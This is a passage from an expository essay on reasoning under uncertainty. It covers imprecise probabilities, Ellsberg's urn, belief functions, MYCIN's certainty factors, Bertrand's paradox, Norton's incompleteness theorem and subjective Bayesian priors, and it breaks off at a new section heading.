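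If η is very large, the prior has almost no effect, and the method is close to ordinary regression. If η is very small, the data hardly move the weights from where the prior puts them, and each has an expected value of about 0.8η. The weights are then tiny but equal, so comparing two teams by their weighted clues gives the same result as counting the clues in favour of each. Bayesian inference therefore becomes tallying as the prior grows infinitely strong. A different family of priors leads to take-the-best in the same way. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives both rules from another assumption, that the reasoner is unsure how precise the clues are, and shows that using the clues in order of validity and stopping early can then be optimal.

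Parpart and colleagues tried priors of different strengths on the 20 datasets from the earlier contest. In every dataset, some intermediate strength predicted better than tallying at every training sample size. Even the version closest to ordinary regression beat tallying, since it no longer had to learn the direction of each clue. They also found that take-the-best predicted house prices better than regression with 20 training cases but worse with 100. In their view, a person with the right prior never gains by ignoring information.

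This explains the success of heuristics better than simplicity does, because it accounts for both the wins and the losses. But it depends on having the right prior, and the simulations show which strengths did well only after the predictions have been scored. Someone with 20 house prices has to choose a strength before valuing a new house. They could base the choice on knowledge of the housing market. Otherwise, they would usually hold back some of the 20 houses, test several strengths on them, and keep the one with the smallest errors.

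## Must a degree of uncertainty be a single number?

A valuer estimating the price of a house from 20 past sales can use a weak prior or a strong one, and may have no good reason to prefer either. The two priors give different probabilities that the house will fetch more than the asking price. The valuer could choose one figure or report both. Reporting both conflicts with the assumption at the start of Cox's derivation that a reasoner can rank any two statements by plausibility and give each a single number. The dispute over whether probability can represent every state of uncertainty is mostly about that assumption.

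### Keynes's umbrella

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), denied that all probabilities are comparable. Suppose the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes thought that rain might then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that it is rational "to allow caprice to determine us" in deciding whether to take an umbrella. Or suppose that one scientific generalisation rests on more experiments than another, but the experiments behind the other varied the conditions more carefully. Keynes thought that the probabilities of these generalisations need not be comparable either.

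Keynes accepted that some probabilities have numerical values, and that we can rank others without measuring them. He discussed a court case about a woman who had lost her chance in a competition with 12 prizes for 50 finalists. She had come first in her district, which clearly raised her chance above 12/50, though nobody could say by how much.

Followers of Laplace would reply that the number exists but we don't know it. Keynes answered that further evidence would give us a new probability, based on different information, rather than reveal the old one. He pictured several paths from impossibility to certainty. One probability is greater than another if it lies further along the same path, and probabilities on separate paths can't be ranked. Cox's theorem assumes that degrees of plausibility are real numbers, which all lie on one path, so it does not apply to a reasoner like Keynes.

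The walker must either take the umbrella or leave it, but that choice need not reveal a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that a small improvement can distinguish a tie from a lack of comparison. Someone who values two bets exactly equally will choose whichever one has a penny added, while someone who cannot compare them may remain undecided.

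### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gave the best-known example of choices that no probabilities can explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
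| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If they were choosing the more probable win, the first preference would mean that red is more probable than black. The second would mean that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is more probable than red. Changing the size of the prize makes no difference.

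These choices violate the sure-thing principle, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived probabilities from preferences. Under this principle, a choice between two bets should not depend on outcomes for which both pay the same. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, as do III and IV. If the ball is not yellow, I pays the same as III, and II pays the same as IV. Yet many of the people Ellsberg questioned, including Savage, kept to their answers after he had explained the conflict.

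Ellsberg thought that people who prefer bets I and IV were responding to ambiguity, by which he meant a lack of information about the probabilities. They know that bets I and IV win with chances of 1/3 and 2/3, but they don't know the chances for II and III. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest instead that people are suspicious out of habit, since someone who offers a bet on an urn of unknown contents may have filled it to their own advantage. Some later experiments found this preference less often than researchers had assumed.

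A bettor who can choose between black and yellow can remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to decide. The chance of winning is then exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn. This weakens the case for avoiding the unknown colours when the choice is free, but Ellsberg's bets fix the colour in advance.

### Using a set of probabilities

Imprecise probability represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions. For Ellsberg's urn, every distribution in the set gives red 1/3, black some value x between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the rest. The lower probability of a statement is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, while "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3. The set contains more information than the separate ranges for black and yellow, because one could not tell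 from those ranges alone that the two probabilities always add up to 2/3. When new evidence arrives, one conditions every distribution in the set on it.

Philosophers often compare the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The committee needs a rule for making decisions, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, compare the three main ones:

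- maximin chooses the option whose expected value is highest according to the member least favourable to it;
- E-admissibility permits any option that at least one member considers best;
- maximality permits any option unless some single rival is better according to every member.

Maximin produces Ellsberg's pattern because bet I has a higher worst-case expected value than bet II ($33 versus $0), and bet IV has a higher one than bet III ($67 versus $33). The other two rules allow these choices but do not require them.

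The rules can give different answers. Suppose the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.8, and you must choose between $10 if it rains, $10 if it stays dry, and $4 for certain. Every member of the committee values one bet or the other at $5 or more, so E-admissibility forbids the $4. Maximin requires the $4, because each bet is worth only $2 in the worst case. Maximality permits all three options, because no option is better than another according to every member.

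A set of probabilities can also distinguish between saying "one half" because you have seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and saying it because you know nothing about the coin. A Bayesian can reply that the difference shows in how you would react to another toss. Starting from a uniform prior over the coin's bias, one more head raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.505 for the familiar coin and from 0.5 to 0.67 for the unfamiliar one. This represents the difference in evidence, but it does not explain why anyone would rather bet on the familiar coin now. A defender of single numbers can say that nobody should have that preference.

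The most cautious set of probabilities is useless for learning. Suppose someone allows every probability from 0 to 1 that the balls come from the mostly white urn A rather than the mostly black urn B. A white ball triples the odds on A for every probability in the set, but the range is still 0 to 1. With a starting range of 0.1 to 0.9, five white balls in a row narrow it to between 0.96 and almost 1. Peter Walley, who did much to develop the theory, accepted that someone who starts in total ignorance can't learn. He recommended starting close to total ignorance instead, which requires deciding how close.

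### When learning widens the range

Evidence can also widen a range, an effect statisticians call dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether a statement X is true, but a friend knows. The friend writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the coin's own markings. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

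Before the toss, the probability of heads was 1/2. Now that the coin has landed with X facing up, it shows heads if X is true and tails if X is false. Let p be the probability of X. Before the toss, "heads, with X facing up" had probability p/2 and "tails, with X facing up" had probability (1 − p)/2, so the new probability of heads is p. If your range for p is 0 to 1, your range for heads has widened from the single value 1/2 to the same 0 to 1. It would have widened just as much if "not X" had landed facing up.

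White objects that if you know you will have the wide range whatever you see, you should have it already. Defenders answer that the range doesn't show how each member of the set changes. A member that gives X a probability of 0.9 moves to 0.9 for heads on seeing "X" and to 0.1 on seeing "not X", and these average 1/2. The two observations therefore produce different sets with the same range. Also, the observation is irrelevant only to someone who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2, and a person who knows nothing about X has no reason to be so exact.

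That answers the charge of inconsistency, but dilation still causes a practical problem. Suppose you can pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin shows heads. Before looking at the coin, you expect to gain 10 cents. After you look, the worst case is an expected loss of 40 cents, so you will refuse the ticket if you follow the maximin rule. If you know this in advance, you should be willing to pay up to 10 cents not to look.

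In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern show that losses of opinion similar to dilation are rational according to a much broader class of theories than those that use sets of probabilities. Replacing ranges with bare comparisons, such as "rain is more likely than snow", may therefore not avoid such losses.

### Belief functions and the two doctors

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another way to leave some uncertainty undivided. Their theory assigns a total weight of 1 to sets of possibilities, based on the evidence. For Ellsberg's urn, red gets 1/3 and the set "black or yellow" gets 2/3, which is not divided between the two colours. The belief in a statement is the total weight on sets that imply it, and its plausibility is the total weight on sets compatible with it. Black therefore has belief 0 and plausibility 2/3, the same limits as before.

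Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence, each of which assigns weights to sets of possibilities. It multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other and gives the product to the possibilities the two sets share. If they share none, the rule discards the product. It then rescales the remaining products to add up to 1. Suppose two independent witnesses, each reliable with probability 0.8, both report that the ball was black. An unreliable witness's report is no evidence about the colour, so the only weight not on black is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and belief in black is 0.96.

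Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, devised a case in which the rule seems to give a badly wrong result. One doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Another gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The patient has exactly one of the three conditions.

| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis (0.99)** | conflict, 0.9801 | conflict, 0.0099 |
| **Tumour (0.01)** | conflict, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

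The rule discards 0.9999 of the total and rescales the remaining 0.0001 to 1. It therefore assigns certainty to a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

Ordinary probability can give the same answer. If the three diagnoses were equally probable at first and the doctors relied on independent evidence, Bayes' rule also multiplies their figures and rescales the results to sum to one. Each doctor has given the other's favourite diagnosis a probability of zero, so only the tumour is left. The example therefore shows the danger of assigning zero probabilities at least as much as a fault in Dempster's rule. If each doctor instead gives 0.98 to the favourite and 0.01 to each alternative, Bayes' rule gives the tumour a probability of about 0.005.

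Shafer's theory can allow for unreliable sources by moving part of each doctor's weight to "any of the three". If each doctor has a one-in-ten chance of being unreliable, Dempster's rule gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion and 0.01 to a tumour, and leaves 0.05 on "any of the three". Ronald Yager instead changed the rule so that conflicting weight goes to "any of the three" rather than being discarded, but the result can then depend on the order in which three or more sources are combined. Discounting the doctors seems better, because near-total conflict is a strong reason to doubt at least one of them, though someone still has to judge how reliable each doctor is.

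### Possibility and ranks

Possibility theory, which Zadeh proposed in 1978 and Dubois and Prade developed, is meant for vague information such as "several guests are coming". Four or five guests might be fully possible (1), seven half possible (0.5) and twenty impossible (0). The possibility of "seven or twenty" is the larger of the two values, 0.5. These numbers need not add up to 1, because they measure how well each outcome fits the description rather than how often it happens. Each statement also has a second number, its necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of its negation.

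The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn designed ranking theory to represent plain belief and how firmly one holds it. Each statement gets a rank of disbelief, where 0 means one does not disbelieve it and higher numbers mean firmer disbelief. Someone who believes it will rain gives "no rain" a rank above 0. The rank of "a or b" is the lower of the ranks of a and b, and the rank of "a and b" is the rank of a plus the rank of b given a.

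Ranks keep beliefs consistent in cases where a probability threshold does not. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, someone who believes every claim with a probability above 0.99 believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that one will win. With ranks, anyone who believes of each ticket that it will lose must also believe that they all will. Since they know that one will win, they cannot hold all those beliefs about individual tickets.

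Adding ranks would satisfy Cox's condition for "and". But ranks differ from probabilities in how "not" works, since a rank of 0 for rain doesn't determine the rank of "no rain". Similarly, in possibility theory, a statement can be fully possible while its negation has any degree of possibility. Both theories need separate figures for a statement and its negation, which Cox ruled out by assumption.

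### A pair of bets worth taking

The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010), argued that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. He imagines offering someone two bets on rain, one straight after the other:

- bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't;
- bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The person knows in advance that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about the weather between the bets. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both makes no sense. Someone with a single probability for rain would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 0.6, bet B is worth taking if it is above 0.4, and every number meets at least one of these conditions.

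If the probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, however, the expected value of bet A is between −$5 and $12.50, and that of bet B is between −$7.50 and $10. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility, applied to each bet separately, allows the person to refuse A and then refuse B.

Elga considers several solutions. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 0.45, but would then have to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, the kind of precision the range was supposed to avoid. Refusing bet A might instead narrow the range to 0.6 and above, making bet B attractive, but then choosing to wear a rain poncho could make someone confident of rain without any new evidence. A third idea is that refusing A commits the person to taking B. Elga replies that B's consequences are the same whether or not A was ever offered, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat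 the two situations differently.

Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that maximin escapes the argument if the person thinks ahead. After accepting A, the person would also accept B, because B turns a possible loss into a certain $5. After refusing A, the person would refuse B too and end up with nothing. Foreseeing this, the person accepts A. But someone who follows maximin would also pay not to look at White's coin.

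In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014), Chandler shows that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and argues that Elga gave no reason for the stronger one. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit, but do not require, refusing both bets. They also argue that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would prove that any two goods can be compared, even two very different careers.

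The defenders are right that Elga has not refuted every use of ranges. But anyone who uses ranges must choose between a rule that may lead them to pass up a guaranteed $5 and one that may lead them to pay to avoid information. Using single numbers avoids both problems, but it requires people to give a precise answer even when their evidence doesn't supply one.

### Scoring a range

Another advantage of precise probabilities is that scoring forecasts by squared error gives forecasters a reason to report them honestly. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no score consisting of a single real number does this for ranges. Suppose the error is calculated from the upper limit if it rains and from the lower limit if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers "between 0 and 1" would then have no error.

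A better scoring formula doesn't help. For example, a forecast of one half has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not it rains. Suppose a score also gives the range from 0 to 1 the same penalty either way. If that penalty is above 0.25, one half always scores better than the range. If it is exactly 0.25, the two forecasts always score the same. If it is below 0.25, the range always scores better, so even someone who knows that a coin is fair would score better by claiming to know nothing about it.

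This is a serious problem for James Joyce, who defends sets of probabilities as well as the accuracy argument. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that one cannot keep both. It is less of a problem for someone like Keynes. If one number cannot measure every uncertainty, he has no reason to expect that one number can measure the accuracy of every belief. Instead of a single number, Seidenfeld and colleagues offer a score with several parts, in which a later part matters only if the earlier ones are tied.

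Schervish and colleagues found that ordinary scores can reveal a set of probabilities if one asks for every forecast the person would be willing to give. Someone who follows E-admissibility will give exactly the members of the set, while someone who follows maximality will give the whole interval between the lowest and the highest. Someone who follows maximin, is scored by squared error and has a range of 0.1 to 0.8 will give only 0.5, so the rule that deals best with Elga's bets conceals the range. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proposes that the decision maker tell forecasters how to resolve indecision between forecasts, since they cannot do so alone without giving up their uncertainty.

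### What happened in expert systems

Designers of expert systems, programs that applied rules obtained from specialists, had to choose among these approaches in practice. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan built MYCIN at Stanford to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend drugs. Each of its rules had a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which stated how strongly a finding supported or opposed a conclusion. If two findings supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as

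x + y − xy.

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, gave 0.8.

Shortliffe and Buchanan had two reasons for not using ordinary probabilities. Specialists who said that some findings supported a diagnosis to degree 0.7 denied that the same findings supported its negation to degree 0.3. And a full probability table would have been too large to fill in, since 20 yes-or-no findings have over a million combinations. MYCIN worked well despite its improvised arithmetic. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, outside experts rated its treatment advice for meningitis at least as highly as that of Stanford's own specialists.

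The arithmetic gave wrong results when pieces of evidence depended on one another. If three newspapers repeat one agency's report, and each supports its truth with a factor of 0.6, the formula gives 0.94, as though each newspaper had investigated separately. Rules also handled competing explanations badly. A ringing alarm suggests a burglary, but news of an earthquake that could have set it off should make a burglary less likely. A rule from "alarm" to "burglary" applies whatever set off the alarm.

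In the 1980s David Heckerman showed that certainty factors have a probabilistic meaning. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. For supporting evidence, let the certainty factor be 1 − 1/L, where L is this ratio. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 then correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2. Multiplying these gives 5, which corresponds to a factor of 0.8, the same result as MYCIN's formula. But multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the findings are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false, which was an unstated assumption in MYCIN.

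Judea Pearl and others developed an alternative, the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable needs probabilities only for the combinations of its direct causes. With 20 yes-or-no variables that have at most three direct causes each, 160 numbers can replace the table of a million. In 1988 Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published an efficient way to calculate with many such networks, though some large ones remain too hard to solve exactly. The networks handle the newspapers and the earthquake correctly because the diagram shows which reports share a source and which events share an effect.

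Computation seems to have decided the matter more than axioms did. Cox's theorem was nearly thirty years old when Shortliffe and Buchanan chose certainty factors, and it did not become any stronger in the following decade. During that decade, however, designers became able to state dependencies with a manageable number of probabilities and calculate the consequences. Probability theory still helped, since Heckerman used it to identify the hidden assumption that explained why certainty factors failed.

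This history counts against certainty factors, but we can learn little from it about ranges, because MYCIN also used a single number for each conclusion and its worst errors came from ignoring dependence. Researchers have since built credal networks, which keep the diagram of a Bayesian network but allow a set of probabilities in each table entry. Calculating with credal networks is generally harder than with Bayesian networks, so a designer may choose single numbers for speed even where the evidence supports only a range.

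## Does ignorance fix the starting probabilities?

A designer who settles for single-number probabilities still needs starting values. When there are no past cases to count, the oldest suggestion is to give alternatives equal probabilities if we have no reason to expect one more than another. Keynes named this the principle of indifference. It gives each face of an unfamiliar die a probability of 1/6, and card players rely on it when they work out the odds at poker. But to apply the principle, we need a list of alternatives, and someone who knows nothing may have several lists to choose from.

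Norton (2019), in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, adapts an example from Keynes. Suppose all we know about a person is that they come from Australasia. Either they are a New Zealander or they are not, so the principle of indifference gives "New Zealander" a probability of 1/2. But if we divide New Zealanders into North Islanders and South Islanders, there are three alternatives, and the probability of "New Zealander" becomes 2/3.

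We could insist on dividing the possibilities as finely as we can, but a quantity that varies continuously has no finest division.

### Wine and water

The best-known example of this problem goes back to the mathematician Richard von Mises. A jug holds a mixture of wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. The probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water depends on which quantity we treat as equally likely to lie anywhere in its range.

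| Quantity | Range | "At most twice as much wine" means | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine divided by water | 1/3 to 3 | at most 2 | 5/8 |
| Water divided by wine | 1/3 to 3 | at least 1/2 | 15/16 |
| Wine as a share of the mixture | 1/4 to 3/4 | at most 2/3 | 5/6 |

Someone who knows nothing more about the ratio of wine to water also knows nothing more about the ratio of water to wine, so ignorance gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

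Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, argues that a probability has meaning only within the set of possibilities it belongs to. This removes the contradiction, because 5/8 and 15/16 then answer different questions, but someone betting on the jug still needs one answer. Knowing how the drink was mixed would provide it. If someone poured in water up to a random level between a quarter and three-quarters of the jug, then filled the rest with wine, the answer is 5/6.

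### Bertrand's chords

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a similar problem in geometry. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle. What is the probability that a chord drawn at random is longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand gave three answers:

- 1/2, if the chord is equally likely to lie at any distance from the centre, because the longer chords are those that pass within half a radius of it;
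- 1/3, if we fix one end of the chord and every direction is equally probable;
- 1/4, if the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, because the midpoints of the longer chords fill a circle with a quarter of the area.

Most writers concluded that the question has no definite answer, but Jaynes (1973) disagreed in *The Well-Posed Problem*. He imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. He noted that the question doesn't give the circle's size or position, so any definite answer must be the same for a slightly smaller circle or one slightly to the left.

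Jaynes showed that if size makes no difference, the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre must be (r/R)^q, where R is the radius and q is some positive number. Of the three distributions, only the one that gives 1/3 does not have this form. The longer chords have midpoints within R/2 of the centre, so their probability is (1/2)^q, which is 1/2 if q is 1 and 1/4 if q is 2.

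We can then find q by moving the circle sideways, which changes each straw's distance from the centre by an amount that depends on the straw's direction. The distances can keep the same distribution only if they are all equally probable, so q is 1 and the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords agreed closely with the prediction. Symmetry could not guarantee this result, since a precise enough machine could produce any distribution on a given circle. But any other distribution would have to vary from one circle to the next, and people tossing straws while standing have far too little control to produce one.

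Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the same symmetries can lead to any of Bertrand's three answers. When Jaynes moves the circle, he leaves the straw where it is, which already assumes a particular way of choosing chords. Suppose we instead drop a pebble and draw the chord with the pebble at its midpoint. If the pebble falls without regard to the circle's exact position, it is equally likely to land anywhere inside the circle, and the answer is 1/4. Drory holds that Jaynes's argument was already a mathematical description of tossing straws, and that the experiment therefore does not confirm an independent argument.

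According to Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to separate the several problems that the question conflates. The other is to try to show, as Jaynes did, that the question is a single problem with one answer. The pebble example supports the first strategy. Once we know how someone chooses the chord, we can use symmetry to find the probabilities, but we can't use it to find out how they choose the chord.

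Jaynes admitted that he did not see how to apply his method to wine and water. No distribution gives the same answer however we describe the mixture. If we require only that wine and water be interchangeable, more than one distribution qualifies. The one in the third row of the table does, and so does the one that treats every value of the logarithm of the ratio as equally probable, which gives 0.82 instead of 0.83. Symmetry can settle the matter only if exactly one distribution meets all the requirements and we know which requirements are relevant. Jaynes remarked that Bertrand's question also leaves out the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay, so the fact that a question omits a detail doesn't make that detail relevant.

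He still thought it would be a mistake to abandon the principle. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell used equally probable cases to predict how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density. His prediction seemed to defy common sense, but experiments confirmed it. But Maxwell had a detailed theory of what a gas is made of, so he was far from ignorant about which cases to count.

### Two ways to know nothing about a sequence

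Which alternatives we treat as equally probable can also determine whether we can learn from experience. Suppose we will observe a series of cases, each a success or a failure. We could give every possible sequence the same probability. Or we could give every possible total number of successes the same probability, then divide that probability equally among the sequences with that total. With three cases, these priors differ as follows.

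| Successes | Number of sequences | Probability of each sequence (equal sequences) | Probability of each sequence (equal totals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If the first two cases are successes, only two sequences remain possible, one ending in a success and the other in a failure. If all sequences were equally probable at the start, each of these two had a probability of 1/8, so the probability of a third success is now 1/2. If instead all totals of successes were equally probable, the sequence ending in a success had a probability of 1/4 and the other 1/12, so the probability of a third success is now 3/4.

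If all possible totals of successes start out equally probable, the probability of a success after k successes in n cases is (k + 1) / (n + 2). This is Laplace's rule, and it gives 10/12 after 9 successes in 10 cases. If all possible sequences start out equally probable instead, the probability stays at 1/2, even after 900 successes in 1,000 cases. Exactly two sequences extend any record by one case, and they started out with the same probability. The observations rule out other sequences but leave these two equally probable.

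Giving every sequence equal probability therefore rules out learning from the cases observed. It amounts to being certain that each case is like the toss of a fair coin, which is a strong opinion and inconsistent with a claim of ignorance. For 1,000 cases, it gives a probability of more than 99% to a total between 450 and 550, whereas giving every total equal probability puts about 10% on that range.

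But giving every total the same probability is not neutral either, because the result depends on how we classify the cases. If we distinguish two kinds of failure and give every combination of the three totals the same probability, the probability of another success after 9 in 10 trials is 10/13 instead of 10/12. This approach also runs into the problem of grue. After a hundred green emeralds, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 101/102 that the next one is green, and the same probability that it is grue.

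We may prefer equal totals because they let us learn from past cases. That is a sensible reason, but it assumes that past cases are a guide to the next one, which is what Hume questioned.

### The prior inside maximum entropy

Maximum entropy still requires us to choose how to describe the possibilities. Without constraints, Jaynes's formula spreads the probability equally over whatever possibilities we list, so if we list sequences, we get the prior that makes learning from experience impossible. Adding a constraint doesn't help much. If we require the expected share of successes to be 0.9, the method gives each case a 0.9 probability of success, independently of the others, so even a long run of failures would not change the forecast for the next case. For the jug, the method gives 5/8 or 15/16, depending on which ratio we start with.

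Jaynes's formula contains a hidden uniform prior, so Caticha concedes that the principle of indifference still has "a major, though perhaps hidden, role" in the method. He therefore calls claims of absolutely objective results unfounded. He considers the step from prior to posterior objective, but not the prior itself. For a physical system, at least, physics determines what counts as a possible state.

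### Norton's incompleteness theorem

It may be impossible to fix these failures by finding a better way to be neutral. Norton (2021), in *No Place to Stand*, recalls that he long hoped to find a calculus of induction, probabilistic or not, that would start from a truly neutral state. He eventually proved that, under certain conditions, no useful calculus can do so.

Norton calls a calculus complete if it lets us calculate how strongly any statement in some large set supports any other, using only the logical relations among the statements, such as which ones follow from which. The set might contain every hypothesis and every piece of evidence in science. With such a calculus, we could calculate whether evidence favours simpler theories, much as we can check whether a number is prime.

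In Norton's example, a thief is hiding in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh. The police learn that the city is an Atlantic port, which excludes Pittsburgh. This evidence allows both Boston and New York, and swapping the two names everywhere leaves all the logical relations unchanged. A complete calculus must therefore give the two cities the same support. More generally, Norton proves that the support one statement gives another can depend only on how many of the most specific possibilities make both true, only one true, or neither.

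To allow for differences between the cities, the police can divide each one into hiding places. Suppose they list ten in each city and measure support for a city by its share of all the places listed. Boston then has 1/3. Now suppose the thief's confederate at police headquarters divides Boston into 1,000 places instead. Boston's share rises to 1,000/1,020, or about 0.98. If the confederate had divided New York this way instead, Boston's share would have fallen to about 0.01. The calculus uses only the counts, so it can't distinguish a useful division from a mischievous one.

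Norton requires that the support for a statement eventually settle down as we divide the possibilities more finely, whichever way we divide them. This can happen only if the number of possibilities stops mattering. He also requires continuity, which means that when there are very many possibilities, a few more or fewer make hardly any difference. Since a statement that follows from the evidence may differ by only a few possibilities from one that almost follows, their support must approach the same value. By repeating this step, we conclude that all degrees of support approach a single value, so even the support a statement gives itself ends up equal to the support it gives its negation.

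The proof covers finitely many statements combined with "and", "or" and "not". Norton expects similar results for richer logics, because they have similar symmetries. The more questionable assumption is that support must settle on the same value for every way of dividing the possibilities, including the confederate's. One could avoid this assumption by choosing a preferred language and forbidding further divisions, but Norton replies that this choice is itself a judgement about inductive support, made from outside the calculus. He says the same about Solomonoff's preference for short programs, which also requires a choice of machine. If we try to justify the outside judgement with a second calculation and merge the two, the theorem also applies to the merged calculation.

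A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this. Once someone has given each port a prior probability of 1/3, they can divide Boston's 1/3 among its thousand hiding places without changing Boston's total. The theorem rules out deriving those priors from logical relations alone. Norton takes it to favour his material theory, but it is also compatible with a universal rule of conditioning applied to priors that have some other source.

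### Induction relative to a prior

Many Bayesians accept that priors come from the people who hold them. Sterkenburg calls this the Bayesian "establishment view" and traces it to the work of Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage. On this view, rationality requires people to have coherent probabilities and to update by conditioning, but it doesn't dictate which prior they start from. A person's prior expresses their inductive assumptions, and their inferences are justified only relative to those assumptions.

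Colin Howson defended this position in a 2000 book on Hume's problem by comparing induction with deduction. A valid deductive argument does not show that its premises are true, and nobody considers this a flaw in logic. Howson thought that a theory of induction should likewise specify what follows from one's starting probabilities without having to justify them.

The position allows people to expect very strange things. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why it would be wrong, after seeing a hundred black ravens, to believe that the next will be white. Someone who started out nearly certain of seeing a hundred black ravens and then a white one would reach that belief by conditioning on what they had seen.

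Subjectivists can reply that people's differences tend to disappear as they share more evidence. After five white balls in a row, the two observers of the urns, who started at 0.5 and 0.1, give urn A probabilities of 0.996 and 0.964. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem that covers much more general cases. Suppose Maria gives a probability above zero to every statement that Tom does, including statements about an infinite series of observations. Tom must then be certain that Maria's forecasts will approach his own. If the condition also holds the other way round, each must be certain that they will come to agree.

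That condition is easy to violate. Equal sequences and equal totals both give every finite sequence a positive probability, but they differ in the long run. Under equal sequences, the share of successes is certain to approach one half, while under equal totals that exact limit has probability zero. If nine cases in ten turn out to be successes, the equal-sequences forecast will stay near 0.5 and the equal-totals forecast near 0.9, however much evidence there is.

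Even when opinions do merge, the theorem puts no limit on how much evidence that takes. Norton points out that for any fixed body of evidence, some prior will cancel its effect. Ten white balls in a row multiply the odds on urn A by 59,049, but an observer who started with odds of 59,049 to 1 against urn A will now be undecided. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, since both observers may have ruled out the urn the balls come from.

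### Why stay close to a prejudice?

De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, challenges Howson's comparison with deduction. Howson wanted to justify the step from prior to posterior without justifying the prior. De Canson draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that inquiry has to begin with the beliefs and prejudices people already have. On this view, people need to justify only changes in their beliefs.

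Conditioning preserves as much of the prior as the new evidence allows. De Canson asks why anyone should stay as close as possible to a prior that is only a prejudice. A justification of conditioning must therefore address whether the prior is worth preserving.

A weaker version of the rule forbids only the combination of having a certain prior, learning the evidence and failing to adopt the corresponding posterior. De Canson notes that some of the most popular arguments for conditioning, including one based on sure losses, support only this version, which doesn't determine which posterior anyone ought to adopt. Howson needs the stronger claim that people who have a certain prior ought to adopt the corresponding posterior. The most prominent argument for the stronger claim is that conditioning leads to the most accurate beliefs, as estimated from the prior, but that estimate has no authority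 if the prior has none.

According to de Canson, a subjectivist must therefore either say which priors people ought to have or give up conditioning as the solution to Hume's problem. Ramsey did not think conditioning could solve it. He recommended habits of mind that mostly produce true beliefs, such as matching one's degrees of belief to observed frequencies.

De Canson also sees merit in subjectivism, arguing in *Why Subjectivism?* that the dispute is really about how to conceive of rationality, and that critics overlook one conception on which subjectivism is attractive.

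A subjectivist could also settle for the weaker version of the rule. Under this version, people still cannot keep their prior, accept the evidence and reject the posterior, just as in logic they cannot accept the premises of a valid argument and reject its conclusion. This preserves much of Howson's comparison with deduction. But it does not answer Hume, because the person who expects a white raven after a hundred black ones also obeys the rule.

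## Is there one rule for taking in new information?

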